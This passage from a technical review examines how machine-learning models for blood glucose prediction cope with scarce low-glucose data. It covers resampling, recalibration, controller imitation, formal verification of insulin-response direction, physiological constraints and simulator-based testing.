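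SMOTE had mixed effects in a more recent study of low glucose. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) predicted which hospital patients would have low glucose around the time of a colonoscopy in *Development of an interpretable machine learning model and web application*. Their development data had 551 patients, 82 of whom had low glucose. SMOTE raised the ROC-AUC by 0.024 for a neural network and by 0.015 and 0.003 for two models built from many decision trees. It lowered the ROC-AUC by 0.005 for a single decision tree and by 0.025 for logistic regression. Even the largest gain could be due to chance, because there were only 82 cases and the 95% confidence interval for the network's ROC-AUC ran from 0.804 to 0.893.

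Xu and colleagues acknowledge that SMOTE can damage calibration, but they argue that it had a limited effect here because their network had the lowest Brier score, 0.116. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a low and 0 otherwise. Forecasting the average risk, 14.9%, for every patient would have scored 0.127, better than the other four models, which scored 0.129 to 0.339. If SMOTE inflated the predicted risks, that would explain how models that rank patients fairly well could score worse than a constant forecast. Xu and colleagues compare ROC-AUC with and without SMOTE but not the Brier score, so their results can't confirm this.

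### Recalibration, alarm thresholds and the choice of task

Developers can repair most of this damage after training. If resampling multiplied the odds by 24, dividing them by 24 restores the original scale. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this by refitting a single number on the original data, which brought the median calibration intercept to between −0.07 and 0.03. Because this correction moves all the risks up or down together, it does not fix predictions that are too spread out, a problem that SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling also caused. Rebalancing and then recalibrating is worthwhile only if it makes the model rank patients better, which it did not do in these simulations.

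Moving the alarm threshold is simpler than rebalancing the data. In the ovarian cancer data, the ordinary model caught only about 30% of cancers when it flagged risks above 50%. With a threshold of 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, it matched the rebalanced models, which caught 69–75%. The threshold on a rebalanced model needs as much care. If lows make up 4% of cases, a 50% threshold on a model with balanced training data corresponds to a true risk of 4%. For the alarm to sound at a true risk of 10%, the threshold would have to be 73%.

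Supporters of Balanced MSE and Dist Loss can reply that they want accurate predictions at every level of potassium or glucose, however few patients have that level, rather than estimates of risk. This goal is legitimate, and the results on logistic regression don't refute it, but pursuing it gives up the calibration that a doctor would probably expect from a predicted value.

Rebalancing helps an alarm if it makes the model better at telling patients apart, and that gain will survive recalibration. If rebalancing only stretches the predictions outward, recalibration will undo the stretching, as in the bell-curve example. Nie and colleagues report the size of errors but not how well each model separates high potassium from normal, so their results don't show whether Dist Loss would catch more dangerous cases at the same rate of false alarms.

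### Whether weights still matter in large networks

Reweighting may not work in very large networks, because they can fit every training example exactly. The loss on each example is then zero, so giving a rare example 100 times the weight leaves the total loss at zero. The weights can still affect the path that training takes, but they do not change which networks have the lowest possible loss.

Ren and colleagues cite earlier work in which reweighting had limited effect on classification. In their own test on artificial data, reweighting did better than ordinary squared error, but its error grew as the imbalance worsened. The test fitted a straight line, so it is weak evidence about large networks.

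The potassium data are more relevant, and the results are mixed. On the full dataset, LDS reduced the rare-value error by 15%. Nie and colleagues also made eight smaller datasets with different degrees of imbalance. LDS changed the rare-value error by about 1% or less in seven and reduced it by 5% in the eighth. Dist Loss, which also uses weights, reduced this error by 8% to 34%. Its advantage suggests that the networks had usable information about rare values that training with LDS did not exploit.

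The weights in the HH loss clearly mattered. The network trained with that loss was fairly small, and future glucose is too uncertain to fit exactly from past readings, so plenty of error remained for the weights to act on. None of these studies tested this explanation directly by training networks of different sizes on the same data.

### When new labels are available on demand

All of these methods work with a fixed set of rare examples, but researchers at the University of Virginia could generate as many as they wanted. Their insulin controller predicts glucose from a set of equations every five minutes and searches for the best dose. The search takes a lot of computing for a small pump. In *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the controller, and it calculated doses 180 times as fast.

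They first ran the controller on 100 virtual patients for a total of 4.5 million simulated days. This produced about 1.3 billion pairs, each with a state and the controller's dose for it. The state includes the estimated glucose, its rate of change and the insulin still active in the body. Like real data, these pairs were very uneven, because the controller keeps its virtual patients in ordinary states most of the time. Castillo and colleagues therefore selected a smaller training set, which they call an Optimally-Sampled Dataset. They measured the difference between two pairs as

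J = (distance between the states)² + S × (difference between the doses)²

where S sets how much the doses matter. The selection works as follows:

1. Start the new dataset with one random pair.
2. Take the next simulated pair and find the most similar one already in the new dataset.
3. Add the new pair if J is above a chosen limit, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat for all the simulated pairs.

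Only a few pairs remain from thousands of nearly identical afternoons at 120 mg/dL, while an unusual low is kept. The dose term keeps more pairs where a small change in state leads to a very different dose. At one setting of the limit, adding this term increased the dataset from 53 million to 83 million pairs and reduced the largest difference between a state's correct dose and that of its nearest stored neighbor by 99%.

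Castillo and colleagues report that networks trained on these datasets were four times as accurate as those trained on the raw data, and that their error was more even across glucose levels. Including the dose term reduced the networks' errors by 25% to 50% compared with spacing the states evenly and ignoring the dose. The test states were also spaced evenly, so these figures describe accuracy across possible states, not the average error for a typical patient.

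By the end of the selection, most simulated states were too similar to stored ones to be worth adding. The share discarded in the last 50 simulations ranged from 76% with the strictest limit on J to 98% with the loosest. Castillo and colleagues take this as a sign that the data were nearly complete. The high discard rates show that the simulator was producing few new states, but a real patient could still reach a state that the simulator never produces.

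Copying a controller is much easier than learning how a patient will respond. The controller always gives the same dose for the same state, so the network has complete inputs and exact answers. There is no noise to cause shrinkage, and deleting a repeated state loses nothing. But two patients with the same recorded history can have different glucose an hour later, and a model needs many such repeats to learn how likely each outcome is. Deleting these repeats would distort the predicted risks, just as undersampling does. Researchers also can't produce severely low glucose in patients on demand. Even a perfect copy repeats the controller's mistakes, including any caused by its linear approximation of the body's response around 120 mg/dL.

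Two of these networks received an Investigational Device Exemption from the US Food and Drug Administration, which allows researchers to test an unapproved device on people. The registry entry, Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, describes an open-label trial in which 15 participants used the network for 18 hours and also used the original controller, in random order. According to UVA School of Medicine's *UVA Study Adds Artificial Intelligence Software to Artificial Pancreas* (2024), time in the target range was almost identical with the two controllers. This supports the claim that the network behaves like the original controller, but 270 total hours of use would include few severe lows.

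The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a later trial in which Pryor and colleagues tested a much smaller network controller on six adults for a week. The network needed about 300 times less memory than the previous version, and 99% of its small automatic doses differed from the original controller's by at most 0.032 units of insulin. There were no differences when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, probably because the controller gives no insulin at such levels, which makes the low range the easiest part of its behavior to copy.

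## Formal verification of neural networks that predict glucose

A test checks a model only on the cases it contains, and usually few of those are low glucose readings. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), which is about software as a medical device, reports that before NASA launched its Deep Space 1 probe, formal analysis of the control software found five timing faults that the developers said testing would have missed. For a network that predicts glucose, a computer can check every combination of readings between 40 and 70 mg/dL, even if patient data contain few such readings.

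In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) used formal verification to check whether networks that predict glucose an hour ahead conform to the known law that more insulin lowers glucose. Some proposed automated pumps would use such a network to compare candidate doses and pick the one with the best predicted result. If the network wrongly predicts that insulin raises glucose, the pump could respond to low glucose by giving more insulin.

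### Three networks with similar accuracy

The data came from the observation period of a clinical trial. People with type 1 diabetes, aged 11 to 57, wore a glucose sensor and an insulin pump at home for an average of 38 days. The paper gives the number of participants as 24 in one sentence and 29 in the next. The networks receive no information about meals, so the researchers discarded windows with a recorded meal between the last input and the reading an hour later. They randomly assigned 80% of the remaining windows to training and 20% to testing, keeping at least three hours between the two sets. The same people probably appear in both sets, so the test results may not carry over to new patients.

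Each network takes seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses, which cover the past 30 minutes in five-minute steps. Its hidden units are of a standard type called ReLU. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The three networks differ in how they handle insulin:

- M1 is an ordinary network with two layers of eight units. Every unit in the first layer receives both glucose and insulin.
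- M2 splits the first layer, so that some units receive only glucose and the others only insulin. The second layer combines them. This imitates physiological models, which first work out how much insulin is still active.
- M3 has the same structure as M2, but with limits on its weights that prevent extra insulin from raising the prediction.

| | RMSE (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% of the true value |
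|---|---|---|
| M1 | 46 | 63% |
| M2 | 47 | 62% |
| M3 | 46 | 61% |
| Forecast of no change | 56 | 58% |

These figures give a developer almost no reason to prefer one network to another. None of the three is very accurate, since a network with an error of 46 mg/dL would predict 106 when the true value is 60. Kushner and colleagues do not report the error separately for low glucose.

### The search for the worst case

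To check the direction of the insulin effect, Kushner and colleagues put two identical copies of a network side by side:

1. Both copies receive the same glucose readings and the same insulin doses, except at one time point.
2. At that time point, the second copy receives up to 0.1 units more insulin.
3. The twin network's output is the second prediction minus the first: z = N(glucose, insulin + ε) − N(glucose, insulin), where 0 ≤ ε ≤ 0.1.
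4. A solver looks for the readings and doses that make z as large as possible.

If the largest z is zero or less, extra insulin at that time point never raises the prediction. If it is positive, the network violates the property, and the solver returns inputs that cause the violation. Checking steps of 0.1 units also covers larger increases, because an extra unit of insulin is ten such steps. The researchers repeated the search for each of the seven time points.

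The search is difficult because each hidden unit can be on or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and its largest value is easy to find. But the two copies of M1 have 32 hidden units between them, which allows up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. A mixed-integer solver represents each state by a variable that must be 0 or 1. It can discard groups of combinations by proving that none of them would give a larger z than the largest found so far. When it finishes, it has covered every input in the set without trying them one by one.

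Kushner and colleagues limited the set to inputs they considered physiologically reasonable. Glucose had to be between 40 and 400 mg/dL and change by at most 25 mg/dL between readings. The dose at the tested time point could be up to 5 units, while the other six had to be background doses of at most 0.1 units.

### Violations in M1 and M2

Both unconstrained networks violated the property. In the worst case, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. For M2, this happened with insulin given 15 minutes before the latest reading.

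Kushner and colleagues' first counterexample is unrealistic. Its glucose readings are 176, 151, 176, 151, 127, 102 and 77, so nearly every step is as large as the limit allows. The researchers acknowledge that patients seldom show such patterns. They therefore repeated the search with 10,800 real sequences of seven readings, from both the training and test data, so that the solver set only the insulin doses. The largest violations were almost the same as before. The table shows one of them, for M2.

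| Minutes before the latest reading | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 81 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 43 |
| Insulin, first copy (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insulin, second copy (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the first set of doses, M2 predicts a glucose of 181.4 mg/dL an hour later. With 0.1 units more insulin, it predicts 207.7, which is 26.3 mg/dL higher. Both predictions also seem too high, because the patient's latest reading is a severe low of 43 and a rise to 181 within an hour is unlikely unless the patient eats.

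This real sequence ends with a fall of 29 mg/dL in five minutes. The first search would have skipped this record because the fall exceeds its limit of 25 mg/dL. The fall may be a sensor fault, but a network in use would receive faulty readings too.

Kushner and colleagues conclude that the violations are not edge cases. The real sequences show that violations can occur at glucose patterns patients have. However, the published figures give only the largest violation across all 10,800 sequences, so readers can't tell whether large violations affect ten sequences or most of them. The solver also picked the insulin doses, and patients may rarely receive those doses with those readings.

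Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, show how dosing advice can suffer when a network learns the wrong direction for insulin's effect. They trained two networks on six weeks of data from one person in OhioT1DM. The networks had nearly the same RMSE for 30-minute forecasts, 21.43 and 21.67 mg/dL, but the slightly more accurate one had learned that insulin raises glucose. The researchers then used each network to suggest correction doses in a simulated replay of five periods after meals. The network that had learned the wrong effect suggested no doses, and glucose stayed in the target range 60.9% of the time, as in the original records. With doses from the other network, this rose to 80.7%. The test was small, but it shows that networks with almost equal errors can give very different advice.

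### M3's guarantee

M3 conforms because of the signs of its weights. The weights from the insulin inputs to the first layer can only be negative or zero, and the weights in later layers can only be positive or zero. Extra insulin therefore lowers the output of a first-layer unit or leaves it unchanged. ReLUs and nonnegative weights never reverse the direction of a change, so the final prediction also falls or stays the same. Training enforces the signs by setting a weight to zero whenever an update gives it the wrong sign.

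This argument covers every possible input, including readings and doses far outside the training data. It doesn't depend on the number of low readings or require a solver, although Kushner and colleagues also ran the search on M3 and found no violations. M3 was almost as accurate as M1, with the same RMSE and two percentage points fewer predictions within 20% of the true value.

The guarantee is also weak, because a prediction that ignores insulin satisfies it. The no-change forecast in the accuracy table never responds to insulin, so it would pass the same check. M3 would also pass if training set all its insulin weights to zero. The trained M3 did respond to insulin, but less strongly than M1 and M2. Namazi and Shakeri tested one forecaster, DLinear, that cannot respond to insulin because it processes each input separately. They treat the direction of its response as undefined rather than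 correct.

A stricter property would require the response to have a minimum size. In *Interventional Flow Matching*, Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026) use such a requirement in training by penalizing insulin effects outside bounds that exclude zero. They note that a model can reach a low training error while ignoring insulin or reversing its effect. The penalty discourages both faults but does not prove that the trained model is free of them.

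### Violations by glucose range

Kushner and colleagues also ran the search separately for low, in-range and high glucose. They ended the high range at 300 mg/dL and limited the change between readings to 15 mg/dL. The limit on change alone reduced M2's worst violation by about 15 mg/dL. M1 and M2 still violated the property in all three ranges, but by much less at high glucose than at low or in-range glucose.

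In the dataset, 6% of readings were low, 44% were in range and 48% were high. Kushner and colleagues suggest that the networks may have done better at high glucose partly because they had more data in that range. The table compares the amount of data in each range with the size of the violations.

| Range searched (mg/dL) | Share of readings | Average share per 10 mg/dL | Violations in M1 and M2 |
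|---|---|---|---|
| 40–70 | 6% | 2.0% | Large |
| 70–180 | 44% | 4.0% | Large |
| 180–300 | 32% | 2.7% | Smaller |

The target range had the most data of the three, both in total and per 10 mg/dL, but it didn't have the smallest violations, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the result. The width of the ranges doesn't explain it either. A wider range gives the solver more inputs to search, which can only increase the worst violation, yet the widest range had the smallest violations.

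Scarcity may still play a part, because a network needs examples with varied doses to learn the effect of insulin, and a glucose range with many readings can still have few such examples. In this dataset, 98% of the insulin values were background doses below 0.1 units. In the counterexample with real readings, the dose rises from 0.21 to 0.31 units, so both values belong to the remaining 2%.

### The effect of treatment patterns

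Kushner and colleagues also offer an explanation based on treatment. People with high glucose often take a correction dose without eating, so glucose falls after the insulin in these records, whereas large doses at other times usually come with a meal and are followed by a rise. Discarding windows with a later meal would not have removed this pattern completely, because some meals fall within the 30 minutes of inputs and others go unrecorded. The one-hour forecast horizon makes the problem worse because the fall from a mealtime dose typically appears only after 60 to 120 minutes, so the prediction may capture the effect of the food but miss much of the effect of the insulin.

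Namazi and Shakeri's simulations support the treatment explanation. In their ordinary simulated records, each extra unit of background insulin was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher, although it actually lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. For single larger doses, each unit was associated with glucose only 7.5 mg/dL higher, but actually lowered it by 3.3 mg/dL. One simple statistical model got the direction right in 86% of cases for single doses but only 5% for background insulin. It learned both effects from the same records, with the same share of low readings, so the imbalance across glucose ranges can't explain the difference.

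More recent results show that high glucose is not always the safer range. In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) used records from 25 people with automated pumps, which often deliver insulin when glucose is already high or rising. They added a 2-unit correction dose of insulin to the inputs when glucose was 180 mg/dL or more, then counted how often the forecast correctly fell or stayed the same. The typical share was 41% for a transformer and 11% and 1% for two recurrent networks. In periods with complete insulin records, the three networks had similar typical errors 30 minutes ahead, from 15.8 to 17.5 mg/dL.

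The same networks responded correctly in nearly every case when Zhang and colleagues added carbohydrates at a glucose of 80 mg/dL or less. People usually eat when their glucose is low, and it then rises, so the pattern in the records matches the physiology. These results suggest that the direction a network learns depends heavily on how people were treated in each range, and that a network with few readings in a range does not always learn the wrong direction.

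### An experiment to separate the two explanations

To separate scarcity from treatment, an experiment would have to vary them independently. A simulator is well suited to this because researchers can choose the doses. They could create four training sets of equal size:

| | Few low readings | Equal numbers in each range |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin tied to meals and high glucose | Set A | Set B |
| The same doses at random times | Set C | Set D |

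They would then train M1 and M2 on each set and run the twin-network search at low glucose. If scarcity is the main cause, the violations should be smaller with set B than with set A, and smaller with D than with C. If treatment is the main cause, the violations should be smaller with C than with A, even though C has as few low readings. Both causes could also contribute. Each set would need many trained networks, since the worst violation may depend on the random initial weights. Kushner and colleagues report results for only one network of each design.

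This experiment could partly follow Namazi and Shakeri's published simulations. They varied the doses only in the test episodes, whereas this experiment would also need varied doses in the training data.

With the original patient data, researchers could run an easier check by deleting high-glucose windows at random until they were as rare as low-glucose ones, then retraining the networks. If the violations at high glucose stayed small, the abundance of high readings probably didn't explain their size. Researchers could also repeat the test, deleting the same number of windows but starting with those that contain correction doses. If this produced larger violations than random deletion did, it would suggest that the treatment recorded in those windows had kept the violations small.

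### Domain of validity

A network's domain of validity is the region of inputs where its outputs can be trusted, and it depends on the training data. Researchers often estimate it with the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the training points and every straight line between them. Suppose one record has steady glucose of 60 mg/dL and no insulin, and another has steady glucose of 300 mg/dL and a dose of 4 units. The hull then includes steady glucose of 180 mg/dL with a dose of 2 units, even if no patient ever had that combination. An input can therefore be inside the hull but far from any data. Kushner and colleagues found large violations within the range of their training data.

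A simpler method is to take the lowest and highest value of each input. This produces a box that is usually larger than the hull, because it includes every combination of extremes. Kushner and colleagues set the glucose limits this way but added the limit on changes between readings, which excludes the most erratic sequences. They also tried doses of up to 10 units, although the highest dose in the data was 5.17. The worst violations stayed the same, which suggests that they occur at small doses.

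*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) presents an assurance case for a network that predicts glucose for an automated insulin pump. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The researchers trained the network on 40 simulated days from each of 20 virtual patients. Of the glucose readings in these data, 99.75% were in the target range, 0.14% were high and only 0.11%, or about 250 readings, were low.

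The network's RMSE was 3.03 mg/dL, far below the maximum of 12 mg/dL set by Bagheri and colleagues. They then tried to prove several properties based on physiology, such as that glucose rises after a large meal. When they let each input range from its minimum to its maximum in the dataset, every property failed. They conclude that high accuracy does not necessarily show that an algorithm is correct.

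Some properties held after the researchers narrowed the limits and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. For example, the network always predicted more than 200 mg/dL after a certain meal if every earlier glucose reading was exactly 180, but this property failed when the readings could vary between 180 and 183. A larger network passed both checks but failed an insulin check that the smaller one had passed. One proof for the larger network took 16 days.

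All of the narrowed checks in the paper exclude glucose inputs below 109 mg/dL, so they prove nothing about predictions from low readings. Developers who shrink the set of inputs until a property holds get a valid proof that the network behaves well on the remaining inputs, but those may not include the readings at which patients most need it to.

### What a network proof covers

A proof applies equally to rare and common inputs within the chosen set, so a single violation at low glucose makes it fail. This is how the search found faults that were not visible in the RMSE. Proving the direction of the insulin effect also doesn't require hundreds of recorded lows, as testing an alarm does.

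Because the search treats all inputs equally, a network can fail verification over an input that no patient will ever produce, such as the zigzag sequence in the first counterexample. The search also doesn't estimate how often a violation would occur in practice. A developer still needs patient data to decide which violations matter most.

A proof also covers only the stated property. M3's predictions move in the right direction, but its RMSE is no better than M1's, and it could still predict 120 for a patient whose glucose is about to be 50. The property in this study applies only to predictions 60 minutes ahead. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) describes a network whose insulin effect was correct about one hour after a dose but much less accurate in the first 30 minutes and after two hours. A check at one hour alone could have missed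 those errors.

Some proofs do cover the predicted values. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, prove that a network N stays within a tolerance ε of known equations f:

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in the set

Their method divides the set into boxes. In each box, it replaces the equations with a linear approximation and a strict bound on the approximation's error, then checks the network against both. If the check fails, the method compares the network with the original equations at the failing input. If the failure came only from the approximation, the method splits the box and tries again.

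In one test, their network predicted 50 steps of a simple mathematical system with a mean squared error of 0.002. This corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.045, less than half the tolerance of 0.1. The method still found 29 counterexamples and could certify only 99.03% of the input set. This percentage is a share of the set's volume and doesn't account for how often each input occurs. If a glucose network had the same result, the uncertified 1% could be the region of severe lows.

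A network can be close to the equations and still predict that insulin raises glucose. Suppose the tolerance is 10 mg/dL and, according to the equations, an extra 0.1 units of insulin lowers glucose from 100 to 99 mg/dL. The network could predict 90 without the extra insulin and 109 with it, and both predictions would be within the tolerance. A developer would therefore have to prove both that the predictions are close to the equations and that they change in the right direction. The method also needs known equations or reliable bounds on them. For a patient, these would usually come from a simulator, so the proof would show that the network is close to the simulator, which may be wrong about the patient.

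Any change to the network can invalidate a proof that depends on its exact weights. This includes retraining on a patient's own data or rounding the weights to fit the network on a pump's chip. M3's guarantee is easier to preserve because it holds as long as the weights keep the required signs.

A proof about a network starts from the sensor reading, which can differ from the patient's actual glucose. *GlucOS* (2024), which describes software for automated insulin delivery, accounts for this in its proofs by representing actual glucose separately from the reading, with the sensor's error as the difference. Proving that a pump will keep a patient safe over time also requires a model of how the body responds to each dose. *Vancomycert* (2026) uses a simplified patient model of this kind for a network that controls antibiotic doses.

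## Physiological constraints and simulated patients as substitutes for missing data

A developer whose data include few low glucose readings can also use what physiologists know about glucose and insulin. The developer can build that knowledge into the model, so that its predictions stay close to physiological equations or change in the right direction with treatment. The developer can also use the equations to simulate a patient, which provides any number of low readings and lets researchers test a controller without risk to anyone. Researchers also fit these equations to data, so a shortage of low readings can affect both approaches.

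### How meals can teach a hybrid model the wrong sign

Physiologists describe glucose with differential equations. A hybrid model keeps part of these equations and replaces the rest with neural networks. *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (Zou, Levine and colleagues, 2024) presents several hybrids built from the UVA/Padova simulator, a detailed set of equations for type 1 diabetes. One keeps a simplified version of the equations and lets a network vary only their parameters. Another keeps only the list of which quantities affect which and learns everything else.

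The models predicted glucose in the 30 minutes after exercise, using data from 143 exercise sessions by 78 adults under 40. The hybrids generally had smaller errors than both the original equations and ordinary networks. Zou and colleagues then used each model to predict which of three treatments, such as eating 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate, would lead to the highest average glucose. Random guessing is wrong 67% of the time, and most of the hybrids and ordinary networks did no better. In one example, a hybrid predicted that eating nothing would lead to higher glucose than eating 100 grams.

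This happens because people usually take insulin with meals. Zou and colleagues reproduced the problem with a simple artificial system:

dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂

Here x₁ raises y, as carbohydrate raises glucose, and x₂ lowers it, as insulin does. In the training data, x₂ was always about 1.5 times x₁. The formula dy/dt = −y − 0.5x₁ therefore fits the data almost perfectly, although it implies that carbohydrate lowers glucose. The formula dy/dt = −y − 2x₁ + x₂ fits equally well and has both signs wrong. More records with the same insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio would barely help distinguish these formulas. Knowing that both inputs affect glucose doesn't help either if the model can still learn either sign for each.

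### Penalizing wrong treatment directions

Zou and colleagues corrected the signs by adding a ranking penalty to the training loss:

1. Make three copies of a real exercise session and give each a different treatment, such as 0, 2.5 or 5 extra units of insulin.
2. Have the model predict the average glucose for each copy.
3. Penalize the model unless it predicts the highest average for the treatment that is known to produce it.

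The total loss is (1 − α) × prediction error + α × ranking penalty. As α increased, the models made far fewer ranking mistakes, and the hybr
models' prediction errors stayed about the same over a wide range of α. With the penalty, most models that had seen only separate changes in insulin and carbohydrate in training also became better at ranking combinations of the two. The penalty still helped when up to 20% of the training rankings were deliberately wrong, although a large α could then do harm.

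A model can rank treatments correctly but predict the wrong size for their effects. For example, a model that predicts a fall in glucose of only 1 mg/dL after 5 units of insulin ranks the treatments correctly, but using it to choose a dose would be dangerous.

The study also provides little evidence about low glucose. Zou and colleagues simplified the simulator's equations for two of the hybrids, and removed a term that strengthens insulin's effect at low glucose, because it represents "a relatively uncommon phenomenon". They checked that the models still worked after the simplifications, but an average error over mostly normal readings would hardly reveal a problem at low glucose, and they do not report errors for low readings separately.

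### Training a network to agree with an equation

Zhang and colleagues, who found that ordinary networks often respond to insulin in the wrong direction, trained a network to agree with a simple physiological equation as well as with the data. The equation is

dG/dt = −k(G − G₀) − S × active insulin + c × active carbohydrate

where G₀ is the level to which a person's glucose tends to return. The researchers fitted all four parameters to each person but did not allow S or c to be negative. The loss adds the squared gap between the network's forecast and the equation's forecast to the usual squared error.

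When Zhang and colleagues added a 2-unit correction dose at high glucose, the forecast from their combined model, a network trained with the equation, typically fell or stayed the same in 85% of cases, compared with 71% for the same network trained without it. With complete insulin records, both networks had a typical error of 16.2 mg/dL for 30-minute forecasts. The equation alone always responded in the right direction, but its typical error was 18.9 mg/dL. Two units lowered the combined model's one-hour forecast by only 3.9 mg/dL.

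The equation may do harm at low glucose. Typical fitted values are 168 mg/dL for G₀, 0.0088 per minute for k, and 0.078 mg/dL per minute per unit of active insulin for S. For someone at 60 mg/dL, the first term alone raises glucose by 0.95 mg/dL per minute, and cancelling this would take more than 12 units of active insulin. A steady background dose of 1 unit per hour amounts to about 4 active units in this model. With that dose and no food, the equation predicts a rise from 60 to 77 mg/dL in half an hour.

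Suppose glucose would stay at 60. Because the two parts of the loss have equal weight, the forecast that minimizes it is halfway between the expected outcome and the equation's forecast, or about 68. The constraint would therefore make the low look milder than it is. Zhang and colleagues report errors separately for high glucose but not for low glucose, so their results don't show how often this happens.

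### Limiting the output in each region

A penalty only discourages bad predictions, whereas a wrapper makes certain outputs impossible. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, divide the possible inputs into small regions and estimate the lowest and highest output of a trusted model in each. They then confine the network's output to that interval:

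output = lowest + σ × (highest − lowest)

The network controls only σ, which lies between 0 and 1. If the trusted model changes at a limited rate, there is a maximum amount by which the network can differ from it, and this maximum shrinks as the regions get smaller. This holds in every region, however few training examples it contains.

Sridhar and colleagues tested the method on data from the UVA/Padova simulator. The trusted model was a linear formula in which more insulin always lowers glucose. They added insulin to each test case and measured how much the glucose forecast wrongly rose.

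| Network | Largest wrong rise | Average wrong rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.84 | 1.32 |
| Penalty for disagreeing with the trusted model | 3.81 | 1.25 |
| Wrapper with 1,000 regions | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| Wrapper with 2,000 regions | 0.18 | 0.003 |

The paper gives no units for these figures, so the rows can only be compared with each other. The wrapper nearly eliminated the error, while the penalty alone made little difference. Some wrong rises remained because the output can still move in either direction within its interval. M3, the network with restricted weights, has no wrong rises.

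This experiment did not focus specifically on hypoglycemia. The simulations started at 150–190 mg/dL, and the extra inputs the researchers describe as low glucose started at 120–150 mg/dL. At real lows, the wrapper would make the network follow the trusted model even if that model were wrong. A linear formula fitted mostly to normal and high glucose could easily be wrong at 50 mg/dL, and the wrapper would then keep the network from learning the correct response from the few lows available.

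### The UVA/Padova simulator at low glucose

The UVA/Padova simulator follows carbohydrate from the stomach to the blood and insulin from the skin to the blood, liver and other tissues. It represents each virtual patient with the same equations but different parameters. According to Zou and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials of automated insulin pumps, and the latest version tracks more than 30 quantities.

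Zou and colleagues reproduce the equations of the 2013 version, which includes two mechanisms for low glucose. One concerns glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose. Its secretion increases when glucose is low or falling, but a high insulin level weakens the response. The other makes insulin more powerful as glucose drops. The simulator multiplies insulin's effect on glucose uptake by

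1 + r₁ × risk

where risk is zero at or above the person's usual glucose. Below that level it rises, until glucose reaches a fixed threshold, and then stays constant. A fall from just below the threshold to a severe low therefore doesn't strengthen insulin any further in the simulator, whatever happens in a patient.

To estimate r₁ and the threshold, researchers need to know how much insulin is acting while glucose is low. Ordinary sensor and pump records contain few lows and no measurements of insulin in the blood. The most direct evidence comes from the few small studies that deliberately lower volunteers' glucose. The simulator can generate a million low readings, but it computes them all from the same few estimates.

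The FDA's acceptance lets developers skip a stage of testing, but it doesn't establish that the simulator is accurate for every patient when glucose is low. Zou and colleagues compared simulated glucose with real glucose after exercise and found large errors. Their study doesn't show how accurate the simulator is at low glucose, because the errors are averaged over all readings and the equations did not include every effect of exercise.

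Simulation doesn't guarantee a balanced dataset either. The simulated data behind the insulin pump assurance case contained hardly any episodes of low blood glucose. Researchers have to create these episodes deliberately, for example by giving simulated patients too much insulin.

### Training and testing on the same simulator

Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*, compared simulated glucose lows with real ones. They used a different, eight-equation simulator to create 323,400 days of data, including extra periods with more than 20% of the time below 70 mg/dL. They then trained ten small networks on these data, one for each quantity in the model, and combined them into a population model.

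On simulated data left out of training, the population model's glucose was below 70 mg/dL 3.6% of the time, close to the simulator's 4.0%. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues then ran the model with the recorded meals and insulin doses of 394 real people. They also built a digital twin for each person by adding a second network, trained on two weeks of that person's data, including heart rate and sleep. The table compares the average time below 70 mg/dL.

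| Source of glucose values | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Real sensor readings | 3.0% |
| Original simulator, average parameters | 5.9% |
| Original simulator, closest of 99 virtual patients | 6.0% |
| Original simulator, insulin sensitivity fitted to each person | 7.1% |
| Population model trained on the simulator | 1.3% |
| Digital twins | 2.5% |

The simulator produced about twice as much low glucose as these people had, while the network trained to copy it produced less than half as much. Testing the network on the simulator revealed neither problem. Fitting the simulator's insulin sensitivity to each person made the simulated time below range less accurate, although it made the times in and above the target range more accurate.

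The digital twins' time below range was 2.5%, statistically equivalent to the real 3.0% within a margin of one percentage point. Part of this agreement comes from tuning. During training, overestimates of low readings counted 8.5 times as much as ordinary errors, and the researchers chose that weight to match the time below range in the training data.

Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel out in the overall average. The twins had low glucose less often than the patients around exercise (2.7% of the time against 3.8%) and meals (1.9% against 3.4%), but more often during sleep (3.7% against 2.6%). The paper counts the sleep result as equivalent, although the difference of 1.1 points exceeds the equivalence margin. An insulin dose tested on these twins could therefore seem safer around meals and exercise than it would be for the patients.

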